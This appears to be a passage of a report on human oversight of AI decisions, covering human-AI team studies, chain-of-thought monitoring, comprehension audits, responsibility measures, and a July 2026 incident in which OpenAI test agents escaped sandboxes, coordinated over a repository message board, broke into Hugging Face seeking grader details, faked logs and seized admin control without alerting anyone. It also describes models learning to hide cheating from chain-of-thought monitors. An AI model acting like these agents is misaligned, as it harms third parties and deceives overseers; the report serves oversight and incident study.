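The effects varied a lot by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on the fairness questions by more than 30 points, but Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions. Sonnet produced those candidates without access to web search, so better tools might have prevented some of that loss.

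Shi and colleagues cannot show that they assigned people to conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the results. The participants were not experts in the tasks, and some reference answers are debatable. Still, the same pattern appeared with two models and two quite different kinds of help.

The researchers also tried leaving people's answers alone and using software to choose between the human and the AI answer. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, even the best selection rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than relying on whichever source was better. The software often failed to detect when the AI was confidently wrong.

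One promising alternative is to show people the evidence an AI has found but not its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which this led people to rely on the AI more appropriately. The benefits agency could try having the system highlight the relevant lines of a claimant's file and reveal its proposal only after the officer has made her own decision.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

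Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the model produces each word of the answer partly from the steps it has already written. On a long problem, it may need those steps as a person needs scratch paper. If an agent writes in its chain of thought that it will fake a test result, a reviewer or a monitoring program can stop it before it does.

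In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's chain of thought caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. But when they trained the model to avoid thoughts that the monitor flagged, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. Using the chain of thought as a training signal can therefore make it useless as evidence.

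Even without such training, a model can do part of its work internally and leave it out of the text. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A supervisor who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning therefore has less assurance that nothing is wrong, though a suspicious passage is still worth investigating. The decline doesn't mean that Astra conceals its reasons deliberately.

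### Testing whether anyone understands the work

Help from AI can also leave an organisation with less understanding than before. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI research understand what they have approved.

The auditors would examine a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how a lab trains its models, even if hundreds of agent runs went into it. The people who directed the work and accepted its results would answer for it. Ideally the auditors would be outside experts in the field who work inside the lab for months. They would study the code and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

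The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and last perhaps 90 minutes. Team members could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers, because the audit would then measure what the AI can explain. For each important aspect of the design, the implementation and the research process, at least one person would have to be able to answer questions. Nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the whole industry lacks that knowledge. A team could therefore pass without understanding the part of its system that worries people most.

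If the team failed, the lab would have to pause any release that depended on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to roll back affected releases.

The auditors would need only a sample to detect a widespread problem. If teams would fail on a share f of contributions, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance, but at 5% it takes 90. The auditors could easily miss a single badly understood component.

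The proposal estimates that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of lab staff's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. This estimate probably leaves out the larger burden. Staff don't know which contribution the auditors will choose, so they would have to understand all their work well enough to defend it. If agents produce research faster than people can learn it, the lab would have to slow down. The audits are partly meant to have this effect, but it gives a lab that fears its competitors a reason to weaken the test.

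Teams might also cram or rehearse answers that an AI wrote for them. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions would make this harder, and auditors would look for records showing that someone understood the work when the team approved it. A more difficult problem is that auditors may go easy on a lab because it pays them or can end their access. No lab has yet tried the method. The proposal acknowledges that if a pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy.

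### Who understands the assistant?

The auditors may use AI to prepare, and the proposal asks a review board to watch for signs that they rely on it too much. All AI assistance raises this problem. If the agency cannot judge its five-year plan and asks an AI critic to do so, it has to trust the critic. If it asks a third system to check the critic, it has to trust that system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* concludes that AI review cannot replace human understanding without a strong case that the review is adequate.

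The regress stops when an assistant produces something a person can check for herself. The officer doesn't need to know how a critic found a wrong date if she can look at the doctor's letter, and a mathematician doesn't need to trust an AI if Lean accepts its proof. But much of the five-year plan can't be checked this way.

Even there, a check that nobody understands can help if it tends to fail on different cases from the system it checks. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is then m² + φm(1 − m). If each misses 20% and the misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% get past both, the same as with one checker.

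Shi and colleagues measured how closely people and models matched in which test questions they got right and wrong. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between unaided people and either model. With these values, the formula predicts that two AI checkers would both miss about 13.6% of errors, while a person and an AI would both miss about 10.6%. The people were slightly less accurate than Gemini, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

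This is a good reason to keep a human reviewer who is no better than the machine, but only if she forms her judgement before she sees the machine's. Someone also has to settle their disagreements. In the study, either Sonnet or the human group, but not both, was right on 28% of questions, and both were wrong on another 22%.

The agency could plant errors to estimate how many a critic misses, as it could with the officer. This would not require understanding how the critic works, but somebody would have to know that each planted error was an error. In the five-year plan, the staff could plant simple factual errors, but not strategic mistakes that none of them would recognise.

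## How much of the outcome is the supervisor's doing

Suppose the officer reads a claim before she looks at the AI system's proposal. She decides she would grant it, then sees that the system would refuse it. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so whether she should override the system depends on how often she is right when they disagree.

### When an override is worth making

Let h be the share of claims that she judges correctly by herself, and a the share that the system judges correctly. If their errors are independent, she is right and the system wrong on h(1 − a) of all claims, and the system is right and she is wrong on a(1 − h). When they disagree, the chance that she is right is therefore

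h(1 − a) / [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)].

If she is right 80% of the time and the system 95%, they disagree on 23 claims in 100. She is right on 4 of those and the system on 19, so when they disagree, her chance of being right is about 17%. If she always insisted on her own judgement, the agency's accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%. An officer who knows these figures but nothing special about the claim should accept the system's proposal.

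If her errors are independent of the system's, her disagreement is still useful as a warning. The system makes five errors in 100 claims, and four of them are among the 23 disagreements, so a second officer who examined only those 23 could find most of the errors. If the errors instead have the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between people and models, she would be right in about 3% of disagreements, and the disagreements would contain fewer than one of the system's five errors.

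These averages also leave out what she knows about a particular claim. If a doctor's letter arrives after the system has processed the file, she might be right 99% of the time on claims like this and the system only 60%. By the formula, she would then be right in more than 98% of their disagreements. A supervisor who is worse than the AI overall can still improve its decisions if she recognises the cases where she knows more.

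A supervisor's separate information can matter even if neither the supervisor nor the AI is more accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it from independent evidence, the probability is 83%. If the doctor flags it only because she read the AI's report, her flag adds no evidence and the probability stays at 6.5%.

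She may also think that a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant, whereas the formula counts every error equally. If the odds against her are 19 to 4, overriding a refusal is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is at least 4.75 times as bad as a wrong grant. She would then overturn many correct refusals, but she would be acting sensibly by her own standard. It is for the agency and the law to settle whether an officer may apply her own standard.

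### What experiments on human and AI teams found

A supervisor rarely knows h and a, and she may not defer when she should. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared their performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

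People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When the AI alone did better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. When people alone did better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the officer does.

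In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each task and the interface stayed the same. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but part of the pattern may arise simply because a strong AI makes few errors for a person to correct and gives many correct answers that a person could wrongly change.

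As a model improves, a human-AI team can fall further behind the model alone and still make better decisions than before, so Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow from these results. In the same analysis, people gained more when the AI was better than they were, beating their unaided performance by 0.74.

Results also varied widely around the average loss. The experiments found losses when people chose among fixed options and a small gain when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference. The data end in June 2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss or gain. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.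 Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to show that dividing the task this way works better.

The analysis covers only the teams' performance on what the researchers measured. An agency might accept somewhat lower accuracy to have a person who can explain a refusal to the claimant, but it should know how much accuracy it is giving up.

### The rise and decline of chess teams

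Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" chess tournaments. Contestants could enter as a person, as a program or as a "centaur", a person who consults a program and chooses the moves. Programs could already beat the best human players, yet centaurs consistently finished first, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025). Centaur players attributed their success partly to knowing their own strengths and those of their programs.

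A human partner can add much less today. Ciancarini and Pareschi note that the strongest chess programs far exceed Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all games now end in draws. People still play better with a program than without one, but Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that this does not show that the pair plays better than the program alone.

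Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated teams of this kind. One partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players and plays at the level of a strong amateur. The other was Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" program chose between their moves when they disagreed. The researchers averaged the team's results over 1,000 games against another program, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

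Deciding when to overrule a partner was evidently a different skill from finding good moves. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. With a strong chess program as manager, the team scored between 0.48 and 0.50. The same program, at its strongest setting, would have scored 0.94 by choosing every move itself. It probably managed badly because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when its weaker partners would have to. A manager that had learned only which partner to rely on in which positions scored higher, at 0.54, without access to the moves they proposed.

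As the researchers made Leela stronger, the managers helped less, and in the two most unequal teams neither manager did better than Leela alone. An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies still did better, mostly by following Leela and choosing Maia's move in a few positions where it mattered a lot. Maia, the weaker partner, could therefore still help, but the managers could not tell when.

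No people took part in these simulations, and a real supervisor cannot look ahead like the oracle. But the result is plausible, because when the AI is much better than the supervisor, useful overrides are rare and most of the supervisor's effort has to go into finding them.

### Why good advice can make a decision worse

Amin and colleagues model when an agency should let a person decide alone, give her the AI's advice or let the AI decide. The person and the AI each have some of the available evidence, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If she allowed for the overlap correctly, the advice could never make her decisions worse on average, because she would not count the shared evidence twice.

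But people often treat agreement as independent confirmation even when both judgments rest on the same evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. For example, if the officer and the system both rely on one doctor's letter, she may count the letter twice and become too confident in what it suggests.

In the model, the person estimates a quantity, such as how severe an illness is. The precision of a piece of information is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so a larger number is better. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, τH that of her own information and τA that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are

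- 1/(τ₀ + τH) for the person alone,
- 1/(τ₀ + τA) for the AI alone,
- 1/T + 2λτA/T² for the person with the AI, where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

The second term in the last line is the penalty for overlap. Amin and colleagues call the regime impairment when the person alone has the smallest error, complementarity when the person and the AI together have the smallest, and automation when the AI alone does. The table applies their formulas to a person whose own information is as precise as what everyone knows in advance. The middle columns give the AI's precision as a multiple of hers.

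| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Up to 1.00 | Never | Above 1.00 |

At 67% overlap, a weak system makes her less accurate, because it gives her little new information and she counts the rest twice. A somewhat better system helps her, but once its precision is more than 10% above hers, the agency would make smaller errors by leaving her out.

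Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform a person using AI if the AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. In their formulas, this is true whenever the person and the AI share any evidence, but if they share none, the person always helps, however good the AI becomes. They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and teaching people to allow for shared evidence.

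The regimes are theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real agency. The model also assumes that the person knows how precise her own information is and has the same goal as the AI. If she overestimates that precision, she may do worse with the AI than the table suggests. If her goal differs, the AI's smaller error may be measured against the wrong goal.

### Measuring the human share

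In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much the outcome depends on the person, whether or not she improves it. They call this her causal responsibility and calculate it using entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is.

If an outcome Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. Let Z be the final decision and Y the AI's recommendation. (In the full model, Y also includes the information the AI collected and how it analysed it.) The human share is then

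Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The share is 0 if the recommendation always settles the decision, and 1 if knowing the recommendation is no help in predicting it.

Suppose that in a typical week the officer overturns 16 of the 800 proposed grants and 10 of the 200 proposed refusals. The final decisions are 794 grants and 206 refusals, which gives H(Z) ≈ 0.734 bits. She overturns 2% of proposed grants, which leaves 0.141 bits of uncertainty about each, and 5% of proposed refusals, which leaves 0.286 bits. The weighted average, 0.8 × 0.141 + 0.2 × 0.286, is 0.170 bits. Her share is 0.170 / 0.734, or about 0.23.

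She changed 26 of the 1,000 claims, or 2.6%. Her share is higher, at 23%, because entropy gives rare and unpredictable changes more weight than a simple count does. The share doesn't measure whether her changes were right, so it would be the same if all 26 were mistakes. If she signs everything as proposed, it is 0.

### Why the share falls as the AI improves

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless. In one version, an operator must authorise each attack, and in the other, the attack goes ahead unless she aborts it. They used d′, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, to describe both the operator and the automation.

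In their example, a fifth of the objects are targets. The operator's share falls below 20% once the automation is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and it is close to 0% when the automation is more than three times as sensitive. If she is more than three times as sensitive as the automation, her share is close to 100%. If they are equally good, her share is between 40% and 60% when both are accurate, and between 60% and 80% when both are poor, because the automation then helps her so little that she relies mostly on her own poor judgement.

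These figures are for an ideal operator, who knows exactly how reliable the automation is and combines its advice with her own observations as well as possible. Her observations and the automation's are related only because both depend on the object. She and the designers also agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the probabilities don't change over time.

The operator's share can be much larger if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. In one case, the automation was three times as sensitive as she was. Her share was under 10% when both used similar thresholds for calling something a target, but rose to between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. She then had good reason to rely less on the system, because it classified objects accurately but according to the designers' priorities. An officer who minds wrong refusals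 more than the agency does is in a similar position.

Douer and Meyer also find that the operator's share can be the same whether she must authorise attacks or can only abort them, and they infer that the two arrangements may differ less than people think. But their model leaves out time and assumes that she always makes a choice. If she is asleep or overwhelmed, a system that needs her authorisation holds fire, while one that she can only abort attacks. Baum and Laux use the terms "gates" and "switches" for this distinction.

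### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

Real operators may not behave like the ideal one. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave 60 students a simulated factory job. The students saw one rectangle at a time and decided whether it stood for a defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students gained points for correct answers and lost points for errors, with the largest loss for letting a defect through.

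The researchers varied how much the lengths overlapped to give half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3. Each student worked with two systems, one with a sensitivity of 1 and the other 2.3. The researchers calculated the ideal human share, measured the actual share from the students' decisions and asked them to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
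|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model predicted most of the measured shares fairly well, but it was far off for the weaker students with the better system, who deferred to the system much less than they should have. Together with the system they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and always follow the system's coloured square.

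A second experiment, with 30 other students, repeated this condition and found a measured share of 43%. It also tested an equally sensitive system with a much lower threshold, which marked about 80% of items as defective when only half of those were actually defective. The model predicted that students would rely on this system less, with a share of 73%. The measured share was 85%.

The students' ratings followed their measured shares closely across the six conditions. But Douer and Meyer found that the students seemed to base these ratings more on how good the system looked than on how much they had contributed. The questions were also mostly about reliance, such as whether the student could have done as well without the system.

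One question was whether a human who uses the system remains responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, weaker students with the better system answered 4.3 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale, although the ideal share was only 12%. They apparently thought a person could be responsible for a process she hardly influenced.

The weaker students' results also show why an agency shouldn't try to raise its officers' share for its own sake. In the earlier example, the officer is right 80% of the time and the system is right 95% of the time. Suppose that half of all claims should be granted and that both make the two kinds of mistake equally often. If the officer always follows her own judgement, her share is 0.78 and 80% of decisions are correct. If she always defers to the system, her share is 0 and 95% are correct. A rule requiring a minimum human share would reward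 her for overriding the system unnecessarily.

### Necessary for every decision, but making no difference

An officer who signs everything as proposed has a share of 0, because she makes no difference to which claimants receive money. She is still a necessary cause of every decision, since no claim is granted or refused without her signature.

Both are true because they compare what happened with different alternatives. Her signature is necessary because a claim would stay in the queue without it. The ResQu measure instead compares claims with one another. If she signs them all, she does the same thing whether a claimant gets a grant or a refusal, so her conduct cannot explain why the results differ. Similarly, a house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned and the house next door did not.

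The useful comparison depends on the question. If the agency wants to know whether the officer's judgement is changing its decisions, her share of 0 is informative. If a claimant wants to know whether anyone could have stopped a wrong refusal, it matters more that she could have declined to sign. She could also halt every payment in the agency by going on strike, but the measure records only the influence she exercises. Legal tests of causation address a different question, and usually start from a particular harm that has already happened.

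An officer's share can be 0 even if she always disagrees with the AI. Suppose she refuses every claim the system would grant and grants every claim it would refuse. Anyone who knows the recommendation can then predict her decision perfectly, so H(Z|Y) is 0 and so is her share, though she has reversed all 1,000 proposals. If she refused every claim regardless of the proposal, H(Z) would also be 0 and her share would be undefined.

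Such officers are unlikely, but they show that the measure is of predictability. Low predictability usually goes with influence when a person mostly follows the AI and sometimes departs from it. But an auditor who used the measure without looking at the decisions could draw the wrong conclusion.

### The coin and the error that never came

Suppose another officer reads neither the files nor the proposals and tosses a coin for each claim. Her decisions are independent of the recommendations, so her share is 1, the highest possible. This is correct in the sense that the AI has no influence on her decisions, but claimants get no benefit from her judgement because she doesn't use it. Douer and Meyer attribute everything the automation leaves unexplained to the human, including chance. A tired officer who overturns a few proposals by mistake raises her share in the same way.

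In a month when the system makes no errors, an officer who reads every file carefully and agrees with each proposal has a share of 0, and so does one who signs without reading. If the system misreads 30 medical reports the following month, the first officer may stop most of the resulting refusals, and the second will stop none. The first month's records don't show this difference, and on this point the share is no more informative than the Spanish police's 95% agreement rate.

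Douer and Meyer can partly answer this, because they intend the share as an average over everything that is likely to happen, including errors that have not yet occurred. The careful officer would therefore score higher in the long run, but perhaps not by much. If the only proposals she overturns are disastrous refusals, one in every 10,000 claims, her share is about 0.002. It would be the same if those refusals were trivial, because the formula does not measure how much harm she prevents.

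The average also requires stable probabilities that someone can estimate. The agency has a supervisor partly because something may happen that no record would have led it to expect.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their calculations support this when the supervisor has the same aims as a much better system and little information of her own. By their account, a person contributes substantially only if she adds something the automation lacks, such as a separate source of information. The benefits agency could give its officer such a source by letting her phone claimants before she signs a refusal, since a claimant may be able to explain a gap that neither she nor the system could resolve from the file.

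## Finding the cause after harm

To explain to a claimant who lost his home why the agency refused his claim, someone has to examine that refusal and work out what would have happened if the people and systems behind it had acted differently. The officer's average share in the agency's decisions doesn't explain why it refused this particular claim.

### Three tests on one refusal

Suppose the agency now has two officers check each claim and counts the AI system's proposal as a third vote. The system misreads the date in a doctor's letter and proposes refusing a valid claim, and both officers also vote to refuse it.

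Most courts start with the but-for test, under which a person caused a harm if it would not have happened without their actions. If the agency needs all three votes to refuse a claim, a single objection would have saved it, so both officers and the AI are but-for causes. If two votes are enough, removing any one of the three would still leave enough to refuse the claim. The test then wrongly implies that neither the officers nor the AI caused the refusal.

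The NESS test avoids this result. The legal scholar Richard Wright named it in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the outcome. Under the two-vote rule, the AI's vote and the first officer's vote are enough for a refusal. Without hers, the AI's vote would not be enough, so she is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second officer and to the AI.

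The NESS test only gives a yes or a no. In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Under the two-vote rule, one other vote has to change before the first officer's vote decides the result, so N is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2.

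| Votes needed for a refusal | But-for causes | NESS causes | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All three voters | All three voters | 1 each |
| Any two | None | All three voters | 1/2 each |
| Any one | None | All three voters | 1/3 each |

These degrees add up to 3 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, so they are not shares of a whole, and a court could not simply use them to divide compensation. They also don't reflect how careful a person was. An officer who read the file but was deceived by a forged letter gets the same degree as one who never opened the file.

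The table assumes that the votes are independent. Suppose instead that both officers see the AI's proposal first and would have copied it whatever it was. If the AI had proposed a grant, all three votes would have been for a grant, so the AI is a but-for cause under every rule and its degree is 1. Under the two-vote rule, each officer's degree is still 1/2. An investigator who finds three identical votes in the file can't tell whether the officers voted independently or copied the AI unless she knows how they would have voted on a different proposal.

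### What the reviewer knew

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. Its risk systems had issued a warning that nobody acted on. The chief executive and two senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023) use the case in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* to ask whether people should always face consequences for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right, given how many false alarms such systems raise.

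Their ResQu measure can't answer this, because it needs many decisions. They therefore add two measures for a single decision that a human made with a system's help. For the first, an investigator works out how likely each possible situation was given the system's information alone (S), the human's own information alone (H), and both combined (C). The human's share of the information is

D(C, S) / [D(C, S) + D(C, H)],

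where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If her own observations determined the combined view, the share is 1. If they added nothing to the system's information, it is 0.

The second measure is how reasonable her action was. It equals e^d, where d is the expected value of her action minus the expected value of the best action open to her. The best action scores 1, and the score falls toward 0 as the action gets worse.

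In the worked example, a system warns of a problem that occurs in 20% of cases. Given the warning alone, the probability of a problem is 72%. The human has seen strong evidence against a problem, which alone would put the probability at 1%. Given both, it is 8%. She ignores the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. The two distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so her share of the information is 79%. A correct decision is worth 10, a needless response −10 and a missed problem −20, so ignoring the warning had an expected value of 7.6 and heeding it −8.4. Her decision scores 1. Although she contributed most of the information behind a harmful decision, it was the right decision at the time.

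The reasonableness score depends on the units used for the payoffs. If an investigator writes the same payoffs in hundreds, so that 10 becomes 0.1, heeding the warning scores about 85% instead of nearly 0, although the choice is the same. Both measures also require the investigator to know what the person saw, which few records contain. The information share also assumes that the person combined the two sources perfectly.

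*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares what happened with what a human would have done alone. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others, which lets an analyst change one variable and calculate the effect on the rest. In the system it studies, the AI decides when it is confident and flags the case for a human when it isn't. An error is avoidable if a human deciding alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if the human would have made the same mistake. The human is responsible only for inevitable errors that the AI flagged. The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for all other errors.

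A test of this approach used chest X-rays, with a stronger neural network standing in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI. There were 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI had not flagged, and 2 inevitable errors that it had flagged. The "doctor" was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors, and a hospital with similar results would know to improve the flagging before retraining its doctors.

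But flagging the 83 cases would not have changed their outcome. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and assign those errors according to what a responsible AI ought to do, which is ask for help. This applies a standard of conduct rather than measuring causal contribution. Their scheme also has no separate category for an officer who would have been right alone but followed a wrong proposal. Her error counts as avoidable, so they attribute it to the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism, even if the AI flagged the case as it should.

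### The attack on Hugging Face

In real cases, investigators face three obstacles. There may be so many contributors that removing any one of them would not change the outcome. The records may be incomplete or false. Even if investigators know what happened, they may not know why. All three obstacles arose in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

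OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be cut off from the internet and each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used an internal software repository to exchange messages and reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

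When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July, an alert about something else the agents were doing led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored with another company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the same storage account. The two companies identified the agents as the attacker by comparing their records.

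OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them similar to ones METR had already suggested for such investigations, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

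### Seven hundred contributors

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

Most of these agents were probably not but-for causes of the break-in. They shared methods, repeated each other's steps and sometimes made the same discovery independently, so if one had dropped out, another could have taken its place. The NESS test could still count many of them as causes, but a list of several hundred causes doesn't help anyone decide what to change.

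Looking at what the agents had in common is more useful. About 95% were copies of a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all had tasks from ExploitGym, and its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Nobody had meant to set impossible tasks, but an agent given one has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. All the agents could also reach the same repository, and without it there would have been no such message board, whichever agents were running.

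### Records that the agents could alter

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They traced a random sample of messages to their authors and estimated from it that these agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part, so the investigators had records of a little over 90% of that activity.

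Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the three investigators could not read them in six days. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents. The model missed a lot of data for one early chart, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. The investigators checked what they could and had to trust the rest, much as the agency would have to trust an AI critic of its five-year plan.

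Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had made the log show one command while a different one ran, or had changed a command's output. They were trying to deceive a program that they expected to grade their work, and there is little sign that they meant to deceive people. The fakes METR found were small, easily spotted tests, but better fakes would have been harder to find. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over its host system to delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the copy in any way that matters.

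### What the agents were after

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. According to METR, however, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task within hours of setting up the board. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to check how they got the answer, so they looked for information about the grader, which they hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

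The evidence for this motive comes from what the agents wrote while they worked. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could assign each agent several motives. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The figures are good evidence that nearly all these agents wanted to know about the grader, but weaker evidence that they cared more about this than about finding solutions. METR writes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the grader.

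Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway, and none of this explains why. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they took up requests from strangers on the board.

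The investigators could not test that idea because OpenAI had deactivated the research model. Nobody could rerun it without the message board, or with a clear instruction to report problems, to see what changed. The investigators also don't know why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and to investigate what motives led to the most serious ones and how training produced those motives.

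### The human decisions in the chain

People at OpenAI made several decisions that affected what happened. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

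On 5 July, after the repository had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and set up a fresh copy. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were exchanging messages again.

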